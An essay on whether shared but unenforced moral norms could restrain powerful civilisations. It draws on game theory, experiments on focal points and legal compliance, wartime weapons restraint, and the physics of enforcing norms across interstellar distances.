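Another commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* similarly doubted that norms of coordination would stop a massively powerful being from trampling a very weak one, though the commenter thought they made obvious sense between beings within a few orders of magnitude of each other in power. The commenter wanted a stronger reason to think that respect for boundaries applied to grass. Critch answered that the norm protects grass less than it protects humans, but that treating a small value as zero is dangerous when the scale grows. The commenter found this reasonably compelling.

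Critch's answer offers a reason to give the interests of the weak some weight, but nothing that would make an unconcerned power do so. Another reader asked what would prevent a vast coalition of civilisations from seeing humans the way humans see oysters or coding agents, and on Hume's view only compassion would prevent it.

### How punishment can sustain almost any rule

Enforcement among beings who can harm one another faces a different problem, because punishing others burdens the punisher. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that punishing defectors is a public good, so members who cooperate but don't punish can exploit those who do. Punishment may spread at first if punishers personally gain more from it than they lose, but it cannot rise above a modest frequency, because once there are enough punishers to keep the others in line, an additional one still bears the burden but adds little.

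Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, studied a possible solution to this problem. The members of a group repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and can then harm particular individuals at some loss to themselves. Some members follow a "moralistic" strategy of cooperating, punishing those who do not cooperate, and punishing those who fail to punish.

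In a simple example, a group has ten members, and following its rule lowers a member's payoff by 5. Punishing someone lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by 3. A moralist follows the rule and punishes everyone who does not act as a moralist. The table shows how much one member loses, depending on how many of the other nine are already moralists.

| Moralists among the other nine | Cost of joining them | Cost of refusing |
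|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 + 9 = 14 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 12 |
| 9 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 27 |

When three or fewer of the others are moralists, refusing to join them brings smaller losses than joining, and the rule tends to disappear. When four or more are moralists, joining brings smaller losses, and each new member reduces them further for the next. Moralists also punish anyone who follows the rule without punishing others. Once everybody has joined, there is hardly anyone left to punish, so maintaining the threat often takes almost no resources, even if carrying it out would be ruinous.

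The result holds only if the harm from punishment is large compared with the losses from following the rule and punishing others. Moralists must also already be common enough, because a lone moralist in this example loses 14 and changes nothing. They must be able to identify and reach both those who broke the rule and those who failed to punish, which is far harder between stars than within a village.

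The numbers in the table don't depend on whether the rule does any good. If the rule required everyone to burn a tenth of their harvest, the losses from joining and refusing could be exactly the same. This is why Boyd and Richerson's title includes "or anything else". With enough moralists, any behaviour that burdens the individual can be stable, whether or not it benefits the group. Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, reached a similar conclusion with a model that combines biological and cultural evolution. In that model, norms that lower the payoffs of both individuals and groups can persist.

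Human groups do something like this when they punish dissent. Bostrom's example is a norm of shaming anyone who questions an existing norm or points out a disadvantage. A group with this norm may never discover that another rule would serve it better.

### Whether a rule must be focal before anyone enforces it

If punishment can stabilise almost any rule, it cannot by itself explain why a group enforces one rule and not another. This may suggest, but does not prove, that a rule must be focal before anyone can enforce it.

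This is right to the extent that punishers have to agree on what to punish. Suppose five of the other nine members punish theft and four punish respect for property. A member who steals loses 15, while one who refrains loses 12 from punishment and 5 from following the rule, for a total of 17. A member therefore still loses less by stealing, even though everyone in the group punishes someone.

Punishers may also need to act at the same time. A citizen who goes after a gang alone will probably die without stopping it, but a sheriff who assembles a posse reduces the risk to each member and improves the chance of success. *Co ordinated punishment and evolution* (2010), a blog post, uses this example to introduce a model by Robert Boyd and colleagues in which punishers signal their willingness and act together. Nobody will want to join unless they expect the others to regard the same act as an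 offence.

A focal answer could supply that expectation. If all the townspeople know that everyone would write "bad" about stealing, each can expect the others to see a stolen horse as a reason to act, even if the town has never punished a thief. So a recognised but unenforced norm can be useful because future enforcers can use it to decide what to enforce. But people who agree that stealing is bad may still disagree about whether it is good to punish thieves, and a thief may escape while they argue. Critch expects cosmic norms to include some about how strictly to enforce the others, and thinks they would leave local populations free to explore their own ideas of goodness.

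But a rule need not be focal in the whole group before enforcement begins. Bostrom describes "norm invasion", in which part of a group adopts a norm and gradually extends it by blaming chosen targets. In the ten-member group, four moralists are enough. Each would at first do slightly better by quitting, losing 9 instead of 11. If they persist, a fifth member does better by joining, and then a sixth, until the whole group enforces a rule that six of its members would not previously have named. Enforcement therefore made the rule focal among all ten, though it first had to be focal among the four.

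Competition between groups could also select among the rules they enforce, as Critch's argument from scale invariance suggests. Members would not need to know in advance which rule was useful.

### Rules that a dominant power imposes

A sufficiently strong ruler can make an arbitrary rule salient without the community's help in enforcing it. In the legend of William Tell, the bailiff Gessler puts his hat on a pole in Altdorf and orders everyone who passes to bow to it. Nobody would have had a view the day before on whether it was good or bad to walk past a hat, but once Gessler's soldiers stood beside the pole, everyone in town could predict the answer to a matching survey.

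Gessler's threat made bowing focal partly because it was public. If he had threatened each person in secret, he might have received just as many bows, but nobody would have known the others were under the same orders. A government can also use publicity to create a rule that needs little enforcement afterwards. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, although a large majority had rejected the change in a referendum twelve years earlier. The state chose the date and made sure everyone knew it. From then on, drivers had a good reason to keep right even where there were no police.

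A norm lasts because several agents expect one another to comply, and each holds back or retaliates accordingly. When a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort or risk, the relationship is one of domination. Swedish drivers would keep right if the police disappeared, whereas the people of Altdorf would stop bowing as soon as Gessler and his soldiers left.

The same test applies to the neighbours' game. Suppose a ruler fines every theft 2, so both neighbours respect each other's stores, and then the ruler leaves. If a thief gains 4, each neighbour does better by stealing again, so only the ruler's power had sustained the rule. If a thief gains 2, each neighbour still does better by holding back as long as it expects the other to, so the habit the ruler created can survive as a norm.

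On this distinction, the strong do not establish a norm in favour of exploitation just by exploiting beings who cannot resist. But a single invincible civilisation that protected the weak everywhere would also be dominating the rest. The commenter's powerful and willing enforcer could therefore give the weak the protection they need even if no norm existed, but only as long as it cared to. The weak would be more secure if several powers held one another to the rule, so that none could abandon it without consequences.

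Domination can settle a focal answer only for those who know about it. Everyone in Altdorf had heard Gessler's order, but no decree could reach the whole cosmic population, and its members do not know who rules where. They could know only that, in general, the strong can often take what they want from the weak. The commenter's case for "good" rests on this fact, which is as simple and as easy to recognise as the insurance argument. Critch's usual reply to arguments from profit is that a practice that benefits one party can damage the larger system. That reply is weaker when the victims have nothing to contribute that an exploiter cannot take, so the case for "bad" rests mainly on how many beings think that they, or others they care about, might one day need mercy.

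## What a recognised but unenforced norm does to behaviour

If nobody punishes theft, someone who learns that everyone would call stealing "bad" has no new penalty to fear. The knowledge can still affect what they do by changing how they expect others to behave. Whether this changes their behaviour depends on the payoffs, as two standard games show.

### When confidence in others is enough

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a hare alone. Keeping the norm is like hunting the stag.

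| | B keeps the norm | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the norm | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A breaks it | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will keep the norm. A's average payoff is 4*p* for keeping the norm and 3 for breaking it, so A should keep it if *p* is above 75 percent. Recognition changes A's conduct only if it moves *p* past that point. A rise from 70 to 80 percent is enough, because it raises the average payoff for keeping the norm from 2.8 to 3.2. A larger rise, from 40 to 70 percent, has no effect because *p* stays below 75 percent.

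The same reasoning can change how a whole population behaves. Suppose that 30 percent of people always keep the norm, 10 percent always break it, and the other 60 percent do whatever gives them the higher payoff. If the 60 percent expect one another to keep it, 90 percent of people keep it, and the average payoff from keeping it is 3.6. If they expect one another to break it, only 30 percent keep it, and that payoff falls to 1.2. Either expectation leads the 60 percent to act in the way that confirms it. A widely recognised norm could determine which expectation they form, provided that they take the focal answer as a sign of how the others will act.

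The neighbours' game in which a thief gains 4 is a prisoner's dilemma, so confidence that the other neighbour will respect the norm doesn't help. In the version below, breaking the norm is even more tempting.

| | B keeps the norm | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the norm | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A breaks it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Breaking the norm earns A 2 more if B keeps it and 1 more if B breaks it. So the more A trusts B to keep it, the more A expects to gain by breaking it. The expected penalty must exceed 2 for keeping the norm to be A's better choice whatever B does. If A has a one in ten chance of being caught, the penalty itself must exceed 20.

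A penalty between 1 and 2 creates a third kind of game. If the penalty is 1.5, a player facing someone who keeps the norm earns 3.5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If both break it, each gets −0.5, and either would have earned 0 by keeping it. Each player therefore wants to do the opposite of the other. Economists call this a hawk-dove game, and many real disputes resemble it.

Bohnet and Cooter (2001) tested a rule without real deterrent force in a game much like the stag hunt, as McAdams and Nadler (2003) describe in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*. After many groups had failed to reach the outcome that was best for everyone, Bohnet and Cooter added a 10 percent chance of losing 200 cents to the less cooperative choice and raised its basic payoff by 20 cents to compensate. The average payoff stayed the same, yet significantly more people made the cooperative choice.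 McAdams and Nadler point out two other possible reasons for this. People who dislike risk would see the new gamble as worse than a certain loss of 20 cents, and the word "punished" in the instructions may have made participants want to please the experimenters.

### Small conflicts of interest

The stag hunt is an easy case because both players prefer the same outcome. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) studied what happens when players still need to match but disagree slightly about where. They asked people to imagine choosing between Chicago's famous Sears Tower and the AT&T Building across the street. In one version, both players would receive $100 if they chose the same building. In the other, meeting at the Sears Tower gave one player $100 and the other $110, and meeting at the AT&T Building reversed the amounts. In another game, played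 for real money, people chose between X and Y. Matching paid each player $5 in one version, and paid one player $5 and the other $6 in another.

Players often matched on the conspicuous option when payoffs were equal, but its advantage largely disappeared when payoffs were even slightly unequal. *Focal Points and Payoff Information*, a later paper on such games, reports that payoff differences of as little as 2 percent left players matching less often than if they had chosen at random. With two options, this can happen only if the players tend to choose different ones. If each has a 60 percent chance of choosing the option that favours them, they match 48 percent of the time.

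Crawford and colleagues explain the failures by arguing that people reason about each other only to a limited depth. A player who expects the other to go for the extra money should give way, and one who expects the other to give way should insist. If both reason equally far, both insist or both give way, and they end up in different buildings. In this account, a conspicuous label only breaks ties between equal payoffs. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* calls that conclusion too extreme, because in 33 other games with conflicting interests, some choices fitted this kind of reasoning and others fitted the search for a focal point. Raising the stakes doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Parravano and Poulsen (2015) raised them, players coordinated better on the conspicuous option only when payoffs were equal.

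These results do not affect Critch's focal answer, since everyone in the cosmic game wants only to match. They do weaken the case for focal conduct, where interests can differ. A norm against stealing is worth more to those who own more, and two parties who both condemn theft may each prefer a different rule about who owns a newly found asteroid.

### Public statements in a dispute

Schelling was more hopeful about disputes in which a third party speaks up. If the traffic lights fail and a bystander starts directing cars, drivers will tend to obey, even though the bystander cannot fine anyone and every driver would prefer to go first. McAdams argued that law works partly this way, and he and Nadler tested the idea with a hawk-dove game.

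| | C yields | C insists |
|---|---|---|
| R yields | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| R insists | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

A player should yield if they think the other is more likely than not to insist. Ninety-five students played about nine rounds, each against a different opponent, for a dollar a point. Before each round in some sessions, an experimenter spun a spinner that pointed to either "R insists, C yields" or the reverse. In others, a student "leader" wrote one of these outcomes on the blackboard. The experimenters chose some leaders by lottery and others by their scores in a quiz about a recent election. Everyone knew they were free to ignore the message.

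| Source of the message | Choices that fitted it |
|---|---|
| No message | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Leader chosen by lottery | 74% |
| Leader chosen by quiz | 76% |

The 51 percent is what one would expect by chance. If the two players' choices were independent, both would have followed the quiz winner about 58 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent without a message. Quiz winners had significantly more influence than the spinner, but the difference between the spinner and the lottery leaders could have been due to chance. Messages raised compliance among both players who could insist and those who had to yield. The increase among those who had to yield is more impressive, because a player who yields to someone who insists earns nothing. But fighting would have lost them a dollar, so yielding was in their interest once they expected the other player to insist.

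Players also rated opponents who followed the message as fairer than those who ignored it (5.30 against 4.54 on a seven-point scale). They particularly disliked opponents who insisted when the message was to yield. Within an hour, players had apparently adopted a random message as a standard for judging one another.

The spinner may have succeeded where the Sears Tower failed because it favoured each player about equally often, which made following it a fair way to avoid fights, whereas the Tower always favoured the same side. The sums were small, though, and all the players were undergraduates in one room. McAdams and Nadler also stress that the theory applies only if both sides regard a fight as the worst outcome. A party strong enough to win with little loss has no need to coordinate, so a public statement would give it no reason to hold back.

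### Rules with mild penalties

In Tyran and Feld's *Why People Obey the Law* (2002), 102 students at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland played a game structured like a prisoner's dilemma. They played anonymously and knew they would play only once, so nobody had a reputation to protect. Each member of a group of three had 20 points to keep or contribute to a common fund, and every contributed point gave each member half a point. If everyone contributed everything, each ended with 30 points instead of 20, but a member could gain 10 more by keeping all 20. Tyran and Feld then introduced a rule that everyone should contribute everything. Violators lost 4 points under the mild version, too little to deter a selfish player, and 14 under the severe version. The table gives average contributions as a percentage of the maximum.

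| | No rule | Mild penalty | Severe penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenters imposed the rule | 30 | 38 | 93 |
| The group voted for the rule | – | 64 | 96 |

Imposing the mild rule made no significant difference. Everybody knew the rule and knew that the others knew it, yet nearly two-thirds broke it. In groups that had voted for the same rule, 58 percent of members contributed everything, while average contributions were only 22 percent in groups that had voted it down.

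People who voted against the rule contributed 68 percent when it passed and 23 percent when it failed, almost the same as those who voted for it (62 and 17 percent). This suggests that contributions were not higher under the rule simply because generous people had voted for it. The votes seem to have worked by changing expectations. Participants expected the other two members to contribute about a quarter of their points if neither had supported the rule, and about 95 percent if both had.

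If players in a prisoner's dilemma cared only about points, their expectations of one another should not have mattered. McAdams and Nadler suggest that some people get satisfaction from cooperating with those who cooperate. Adding that satisfaction to the points turns the game into a stag hunt for them, and a vote can give them the confidence to cooperate. These results therefore support a role for endorsement more than for recognition, since knowing the rule had little effect while evidence that the others wanted it had a large one. Tyran and Feld used neutral language, calling the penalty a "deduction", and they acknowledge that an imposed rule might do better if it openly condemned free-riding.

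### Symbolic fines for not voting

In *Is there an expressive function of Law?*, Funk (2004) looked for similar effects outside the laboratory. Five Swiss cantons used to require citizens to vote and fined those who didn't, usually one franc (less than a dollar). Four later abolished the duty, at different times. Funk compared turnout across cantons in national parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999, controlling for nationwide trends, lasting differences between cantons, and changes in population, age, education and unemployment.

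When Swiss cantons abolished the legal duty to vote, turnout fell by 6 to 10 percentage points on average. The removal of a fine of about a franc is unlikely to explain the drop, because postal voting saved citizens effort worth far more than that and did not raise turnout significantly. Funk concludes that the law had made people see voting as a duty.

The effect of ending the duty to vote varied greatly between cantons. Turnout fell by about 16 to 18 points in Aargau and by 5 to 11 in Thurgau and St. Gallen, but did not change significantly in Zurich. It fell more where it had been higher. About 80 percent of citizens in Aargau had been voting when the duty ended, compared with between 40 and 50 percent in the other three cantons. An almost unenforced rule therefore seems to have mattered most where most people already followed it, which fits the earlier evidence that visible violations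 erode compliance. Zurich had also raised its fine to ten francs, and Funk suggests that some citizens may have come to see it as the price of staying at home.

Four changes in the law are a small sample. In St. Gallen, turnout had already dropped sharply before the duty ended, and when Funk allowed each canton its own trend, only the effect in Aargau clearly remained. The duty was also enforced to some extent, since the fine reminded non-voters of it every year and the officials who collected the fine knew who had not voted.

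### Legal thresholds and moral judgement

A drop in turnout doesn't show whether people's idea of what others approve of has changed. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021), in *Law and Norms*, measured this directly. They reasoned that, without a law, nobody would see much moral difference between selling alcohol to someone a month over 18 and someone a month under, so a sudden change in judgement exactly at the legal age is probably due to the law. They described such cases to 1,248 people in the United Kingdom, each of whom saw only one version of each story. Some rated the behaviour in a matching game like Krupka and Weber's, and others gave their own opinion or guessed the most common opinion in a separate group. The ratings ran from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

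| Behaviour | Just legal | Just illegal | Drop in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling alcohol to a youth | 18 years and 1 month | 17 years and 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Bringing in undeclared cash | €100 under the limit | €100 over | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Driving after drinking | 0.079% blood alcohol | 0.081% | 0.38 to 0.61 |
| Driving on a motorway | 69 mph | 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

The ranges cover different samples and ways of asking. A drop of 1 is half the scale, which is large for a difference of two months. Among students, the effect for speeding was too small to distinguish from chance. Arbitrary thresholds with no legal status produced no such drops. The same pattern appeared in China. The version that Lane and colleagues published in 2023 also includes the United States and has about 7,000 participants in total.

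A known legal threshold can strongly affect what people think others approve of. But Lane and colleagues did not observe anyone's conduct, and courts and police enforce all the laws in the study to some extent. Lane and colleagues also found signs that a threshold has less effect where people think violations are often accidental or hard for the police to detect. An unenforced threshold might therefore have less influence, even on opinions.

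### Norms that enforce themselves

Many norms survive without courts because breaking them has other consequences. Posner and Rasmusen (1999), in *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions*, distinguish six kinds of consequence.

| Sanction | What happens to the violator | Burden on those who enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Fails to coordinate, like a driver who crashes on the wrong side of the road | None |
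| Guilt | Feels bad even if nobody finds out | None at the time, but somebody had to instil it |
| Shame | Feels lowered in others' eyes | Little or none |
| Informational | Reveals an unwelcome fact and loses partners | Negative, since others avoid a bad partner |
| Bilateral costly | Suffers punishment by one particular person | Falls on that person |
| Multilateral costly | Suffers punishment by many, such as ostracism | Shared among many |

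Only automatic sanctions make a norm fully self-enforcing. The stag hunt has such a sanction, because a player who breaks the norm while the other keeps it earns 3 instead of 4. Nobody has to detect the breach or be angry about it. But the sanction exists only while others keep the norm, and Posner and Rasmusen point out that it may be too weak even then, because the violator ignores the harm to everyone else. A drunk driver, for example, risks his own life but still drives. In the prisoner's dilemma, breaking the norm brings a reward, so any penalty has to come from one of the other five sources.

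Guilt can make people follow a norm without an outside enforcer. Posner and Rasmusen imagine a woman looking for a job worth 40 to her, in which she could steal 30 without detection. The employer would gain 10 from hiring her if she were honest and lose 20 if she stole, since her work would be worth 50. If the guilt from stealing would outweigh the 30, she will be honest, and an employer who can see this from her references will hire her. Without that guilt, she would steal if hired, so the employer turns her away. Her capacity for guilt therefore gets her a job worth 40, and she never feels the guilt because she doesn't steal. This benefit depends on the employer being able to tell that she would feel guilty.

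Coordination norms are fairly easy to create because their penalties are automatic. Norms that rely on guilt or shame are harder to create or change because they depend on long social conditioning. Posner and Rasmusen repeat the common observation that norms deter theft more than laws do, but they doubt that all such norms would last long without the laws. Norms of commerce, however, arose before courts enforced them.

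### Gas and nuclear weapons

States have no government above them, so restraint in war seems a promising example of an unenforced norm. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the book that introduced focal points, Schelling asked why the armies in Europe did not use poison gas against each other in the Second World War. Enemies who could hardly negotiate needed a limit that each could expect the other to guess. They might have allowed gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, but such rules leave open how much, where and when. "No gas" was the only limit simple enough for both sides to find without discussion. Schelling argued that nuclear weapons were similar. A small one might do no more damage than a large conventional bomb, but a tradition of treating all nuclear weapons as different made "none" the natural limit. In his 2005 Nobel lecture, he called the sixty years without their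 use in war astonishing.

Focality explains where the line was, but not why states stayed behind it. Both sides in Europe had large stocks of gas, and many parties to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned its use, had reserved the right to reply in kind. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used gas in China, against opponents who could not respond in kind. The rule held best where the victims could retaliate. Such retaliation is a form of enforcement, a bilateral costly sanction in Posner and Rasmusen's terms.

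The prisoner's dilemma shows how strong this sanction can be. Suppose two states have some chance of facing each other again after every round, and each will keep the norm until the other breaks it and then break it for good. Keeping the norm earns 3 every round. Breaking it earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. If the chance of another round is 50 percent, both have an expected total of 6. If the chance is higher, keeping the norm earns more.

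Nuclear restraint is a better candidate for an unenforced norm. The United States lost in Vietnam, the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan and Britain fought Argentina in 1982, all without using nuclear weapons on opponents who had none. North Vietnam had nuclear-armed friends, but Argentina had no nuclear ally to retaliate on its behalf. Even so, Britain could have expected a nuclear attack to cause outrage, lose it allies and make other states feel freer to use such weapons, perhaps against Britain. It also had little military need for them. This history is therefore good evidence that a simple rule can guide states without a central enforcer, but weak evidence that recognition would restrain them if violations had no consequences.

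### Beings unlike humans

The calculations for the two games would apply to any being that acts on its expectations and tries to do well by its own standards. In the stag hunt, a civilisation of machines would need the same 75 percent confidence if it valued the outcomes in the same proportions. Automatic sanctions should also work among such beings, because they require neither feelings nor a punisher. Informational sanctions might work too, where beings can choose their partners and see how those partners have behaved.

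The spinner's effect would carry over only in part. Once each side in a hawk-dove game expects the other to follow a public signal, following it is the best reply for any kind of being. But the payoffs don't explain why students began to expect this of each other, and beings with different habits of attention might ignore the signal. They would also need a signal that assigned roles, and "Stealing is bad" doesn't specify which of two claimants should yield.

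The results on mild rules and voting depend much more on human nature. A player who cared only about points would have contributed nothing under Tyran and Feld's mild rule, however many others had voted for it. Swiss citizens went to the polls partly from a sense of duty. Other social species might evolve similar motives, since a being known to return cooperation attracts partners, but they might not. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, a being without guilt, shame or a liking for reciprocity could recognise the norm with certainty, expect everyone else to keep it, and still break it.

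## What enforcement across interstellar distances would require

A being without guilt, shame or a liking for reciprocity might still keep a norm if it expected somebody to punish a breach. On Earth the punisher is usually a neighbour, a court or another state. An enforcer in another star system would have to:

1. detect the violation;
2. attribute it to the right party;
3. reach the violator;
4. have enough force to harm or stop it;
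5. be committed to acting when the time comes;
6. have a motive to bear the cost;
7. agree with other enforcers on what counts as a violation, if it cannot act alone.

### Detecting and attributing a violation

News travels no faster than light, so an enforcer 1,000 light years away learns of a violation at least 1,000 years late. If the violation is an invasion, the enforcer may have much less than 1,000 years between learning of it and the ships' arrival. Suppose a civilisation 1,000 light years away starts expanding in all directions at a fraction *f* of the speed of light. Light from its departure arrives after 1,000 years and its ships after 1,000/*f* years, so the enforcer has 1,000 years' warning if the ships travel at half the speed of light, 111 years at 90 percent and about 10 years at 99 percent.

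Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) describes how an expanding civilisation could avoid notice. In each galaxy it settled, it would postpone any activity visible from afar until the light could no longer escape the region it was going to occupy. Outsiders would discover the civilisation only when it arrived. Enforcers could hide in the same way, so seeing no sign of them is weak evidence that nobody is watching. However, hidden enforcers would deter others only if those others suspected they existed.

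An observer can't identify a violation just by seeing the act. Critch's definition of stealing refers to permission and to expectations about who controls what. A distant telescope might show ships from one star system removing ice from the moons of another, but the images would look the same whether the ice was stolen or bought.

The enforcer must also decide whom to hold responsible. The ships might belong to a colony that had rebelled against its home world centuries earlier. Ord warns that a civilisation's values may drift so far over long periods that it seems more accurate to say a new civilisation has replaced it. A punitive expedition might find only the thieves' remote descendants, who could by then condemn the theft.

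### Reaching the violator with enough force

A spacecraft needs about 0.2 percent of the speed of light to escape the Milky Way from Earth's position. At that speed, it would take 500,000 years to travel 1,000 light years. Much faster craft may be possible, but Ord notes that stopping at the destination is very difficult because carrying fuel to brake greatly increases the energy needed at launch.

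The crudest penalty, striking a planet, is the easiest to deliver because the weapon does not need to brake. An enforcer who wants to free captives or return stolen goods must slow down to arrive intact. But using the easiest penalty to enforce one norm could violate another, since Critch guesses in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* that it is bad for one civilisation to destroy another. This judgement is pro tanto, so a grave enough crime might outweigh it, but destroying a civilisation would be worse than most thefts.

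Whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage is an open question. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, the futurist suggests that distance makes a target safer. A missile fired at somebody on Mars would take months to arrive, giving them time to move away. Planets cannot move away, however, and their orbits are predictable. A civilisation that lived in many small habitats around many stars would be much harder to defeat. An enforcer might be able to hurt it but not stop it, and would risk retaliation from the survivors.

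The enforcer would also have to plan with old information. It sees a violator 1,000 light years away as it was 1,000 years ago, and its forces need at least another 1,000 years to get there. If the violator's strength grows by 0.1 percent a year, it will be more than seven times as strong when they arrive as it looked when they left.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose a civilisation can gain *g* immediately by breaking a norm. Let *p* be the chance that enforcers detect the violation, attribute it correctly and succeed in punishing it, and let *F* be the size of the penalty. The penalty comes *T* years later, and the violator multiplies the importance of future losses by a factor δ for every year of delay. The threat deters the violator only if

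*p* × *F* × δ^*T* > *g*

If the enforcer is at distance *D* from the violator, news of the violation takes at least *D*/*c* to reach it, where *c* is the speed of light, and the response takes at least as long to come back. So the time *T* between the violation and the arrival of the response is at least 2*D*/*c*.

At a distance of 1,000 light years, the delay is at least 2,000 years. With a yearly factor of 0.999, the expected penalty, *p* × *F*, must be more than seven times the gain, because 0.999 to the power 2,000 is about 0.135. If the chance of punishment is one half, the penalty itself must be nearly 15 times the gain.

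A factor of 0.999 implies great patience by human standards, because a loss must be almost 700 years away to count half as much as one today. The factor can also represent uncertainty about survival. A civilisation that cares equally about every year but has a one in a thousand chance of collapsing each year would discount at the same rate.

The table shows how many times larger than the gain the expected penalty must be, if the response travels at the speed of light.

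| Distance in light years | Yearly factor 0.99 | Yearly factor 0.999 | Yearly factor 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.02 | 1.002 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 540 million | 7.4 | 1.22 |
| 10,000 | about 10^87 | 490 million | 7.4 |

Slower responses make deterrence much harder. News of a violation 1,000 light years away takes 1,000 years to reach the enforcer, and ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light take another 10,000 years to reach the violator. With a yearly discount factor of 0.999, the expected penalty must then be about 60,000 times the gain to deter the violation.

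An enforcer can raise the penalty only so far, because a violator cannot lose more than everything it has. After a delay of 2,000 years, even certain destruction counts for only 13.5 percent of the value the violator places on its future at that point. If the violator gains more than this by breaking the norm, no threat will deter it.

The condition is also too lenient for violations that keep producing gains. Suppose a civilisation gains 1 every year by exploiting weaker beings. With a yearly discount factor of 0.999, gains that continue forever are worth 1,000 today, and the first 2,000 years provide about 865 of that. An enforcer who arrives after 2,000 years and only ends the exploitation removes the remaining 135. To make the exploitation unprofitable from the start, the enforcer would also have to impose a penalty of about 6,400 times the yearly gain, which would not help the victims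 who had already died.

### Controlled and influenced regions

The deterrence condition can be rearranged to give the greatest distance at which a threat works:

*D* < (*c*/2) × ln(*pF*/*g*) / ln(1/δ)

If the expected penalty is 10 times the gain and the violator's yearly discount factor is 0.999, the threat can deter a violator up to about 1,150 light years away. Raising the penalty to 100 times the gain extends this limit only to about 2,300 light years. But if the violator is ten times as patient, with a discount factor of 0.9999, a penalty of 10 times the gain works up to about 11,500 light years. The range of a threat therefore depends much more on the violator's patience than on the severity of the punishment.

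The limit roughly bounds a civilisation's controlled region, in which it can reliably enforce its rules. Beyond that region, it can only influence others, perhaps by broadcasting advice, offering trade or occasionally punishing someone. The Milky Way's disc is about 100,000 light years across, so a civilisation could control a substantial volume and still have no more than influence over most of its own galaxy.

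Placing enforcers near potential violators beforehand would extend control. An outpost 5 light years away could respond in 10 years, and with an annual discount factor of 0.999 the expected penalty would need to be only 1 percent larger than the gain. But somebody would have to build outposts within reach of every potential violator and keep them loyal. If an outpost 1,000 light years from its founders started taking bribes, the founders could not discover it for 1,000 years or correct it for 2,000. Neighbouring outposts could respond sooner, by punishing outposts that failed to enforce the norm.

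### Commitment and motive

An enforcer that learns of a distant theft after the fact cannot undo it by punishing the thief. The enforcer would often do better to save its resources, and a violator who understands this has no reason to fear the threat of punishment. Punishment may still be worthwhile if other potential violators are watching, or if the enforcer cares about keeping its word.

Alternatively, the enforcer could build machines that punish automatically. That would make the threat more credible, but mistakes would be very hard to correct. If a machine 1,000 light years away launched an attack on bad evidence, its makers would learn of it 1,000 years later, and an order to call it off would take another 1,000 years to arrive.

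The enforcer also needs a reason to make this effort. Self-defence is the most obvious one. Critch argues that respecting cosmic norms would help Earth avoid looking like a "cosmically threatening process to be contained". A civilisation that seizes its neighbours' resources might one day threaten the enforcer, but one that exploits powerless beings on its own planet may never threaten anyone else. Enforcers motivated by safety would therefore have least reason to act against the second kind of civilisation, which is the case the commenter on Critch's essay cared about most.

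Delay would also affect an enforcer motivated by compassion. Suppose it funds an expedition now to help victims 1,000 light years away, and discounts future benefits by 0.1% a year. Even at almost the speed of light, the expedition would have to produce benefits worth about 2.7 times its cost to be worthwhile.

### The limits set by cosmic expansion

At the largest scales, the expansion of the universe puts some violators permanently out of reach. The space between groups of galaxies is growing, and in the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, dark energy of constant density makes that growth accelerate. Ord calculates from this model that light leaving Earth now can reach only galaxies currently within 16.5 billion light years. We can observe regions up to 46.4 billion light years away, so less than 5 percent of the galaxies we can observe are within reach. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*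 (2025) notes that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond the limit.

Enforcement has a stricter limit because news of a violation must reach the enforcer and the response must travel back. Measured in today's distances, the two journeys together can cover at most 16.5 billion light years, so an enforcer must be within about 8.2 billion light years of a violation that happens now. This is also Ord's figure for the farthest anyone could travel from Earth and still return. A sphere of that radius contains about 2 billion of the roughly 400 billion galaxies in the observable universe. If the response travels at half the speed of light, the limit falls to 5.5 billion light years, and at a tenth of the speed of light, to 1.5 billion.

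*The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* gives a similar comparison for rockets in terms of redshift. Redshift measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light, and it is greater for more distant galaxies. A rocket could reach a galaxy at redshift 1.7 on a one-way trip, but only one at redshift 0.65 on a round trip.

These regions are shrinking. Each year about three more galaxies pass permanently beyond our reach. After about 150 billion years, each group of galaxies that gravity holds together will be isolated from the others. Our group has only 55 members. A civilisation that started earlier could have affected a larger region, but even one that existed a billion years after the Big Bang could have affected only places that are now within 43.6 billion light years. Cosmologists generally expect the pattern of galaxies to continue well beyond that.

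No single power could enforce a norm throughout the universe, but many local powers might each enforce it in their own region. Ord points out that a chain of connected places can link any two locations, even if the places at its ends can never affect each other. Enforcers at the two ends could not negotiate a common rule, so they would have to arrive at it independently, perhaps by each choosing a focal answer. Critch suggests that focal norms could similarly help coordinate space exploration despite light-speed delays.

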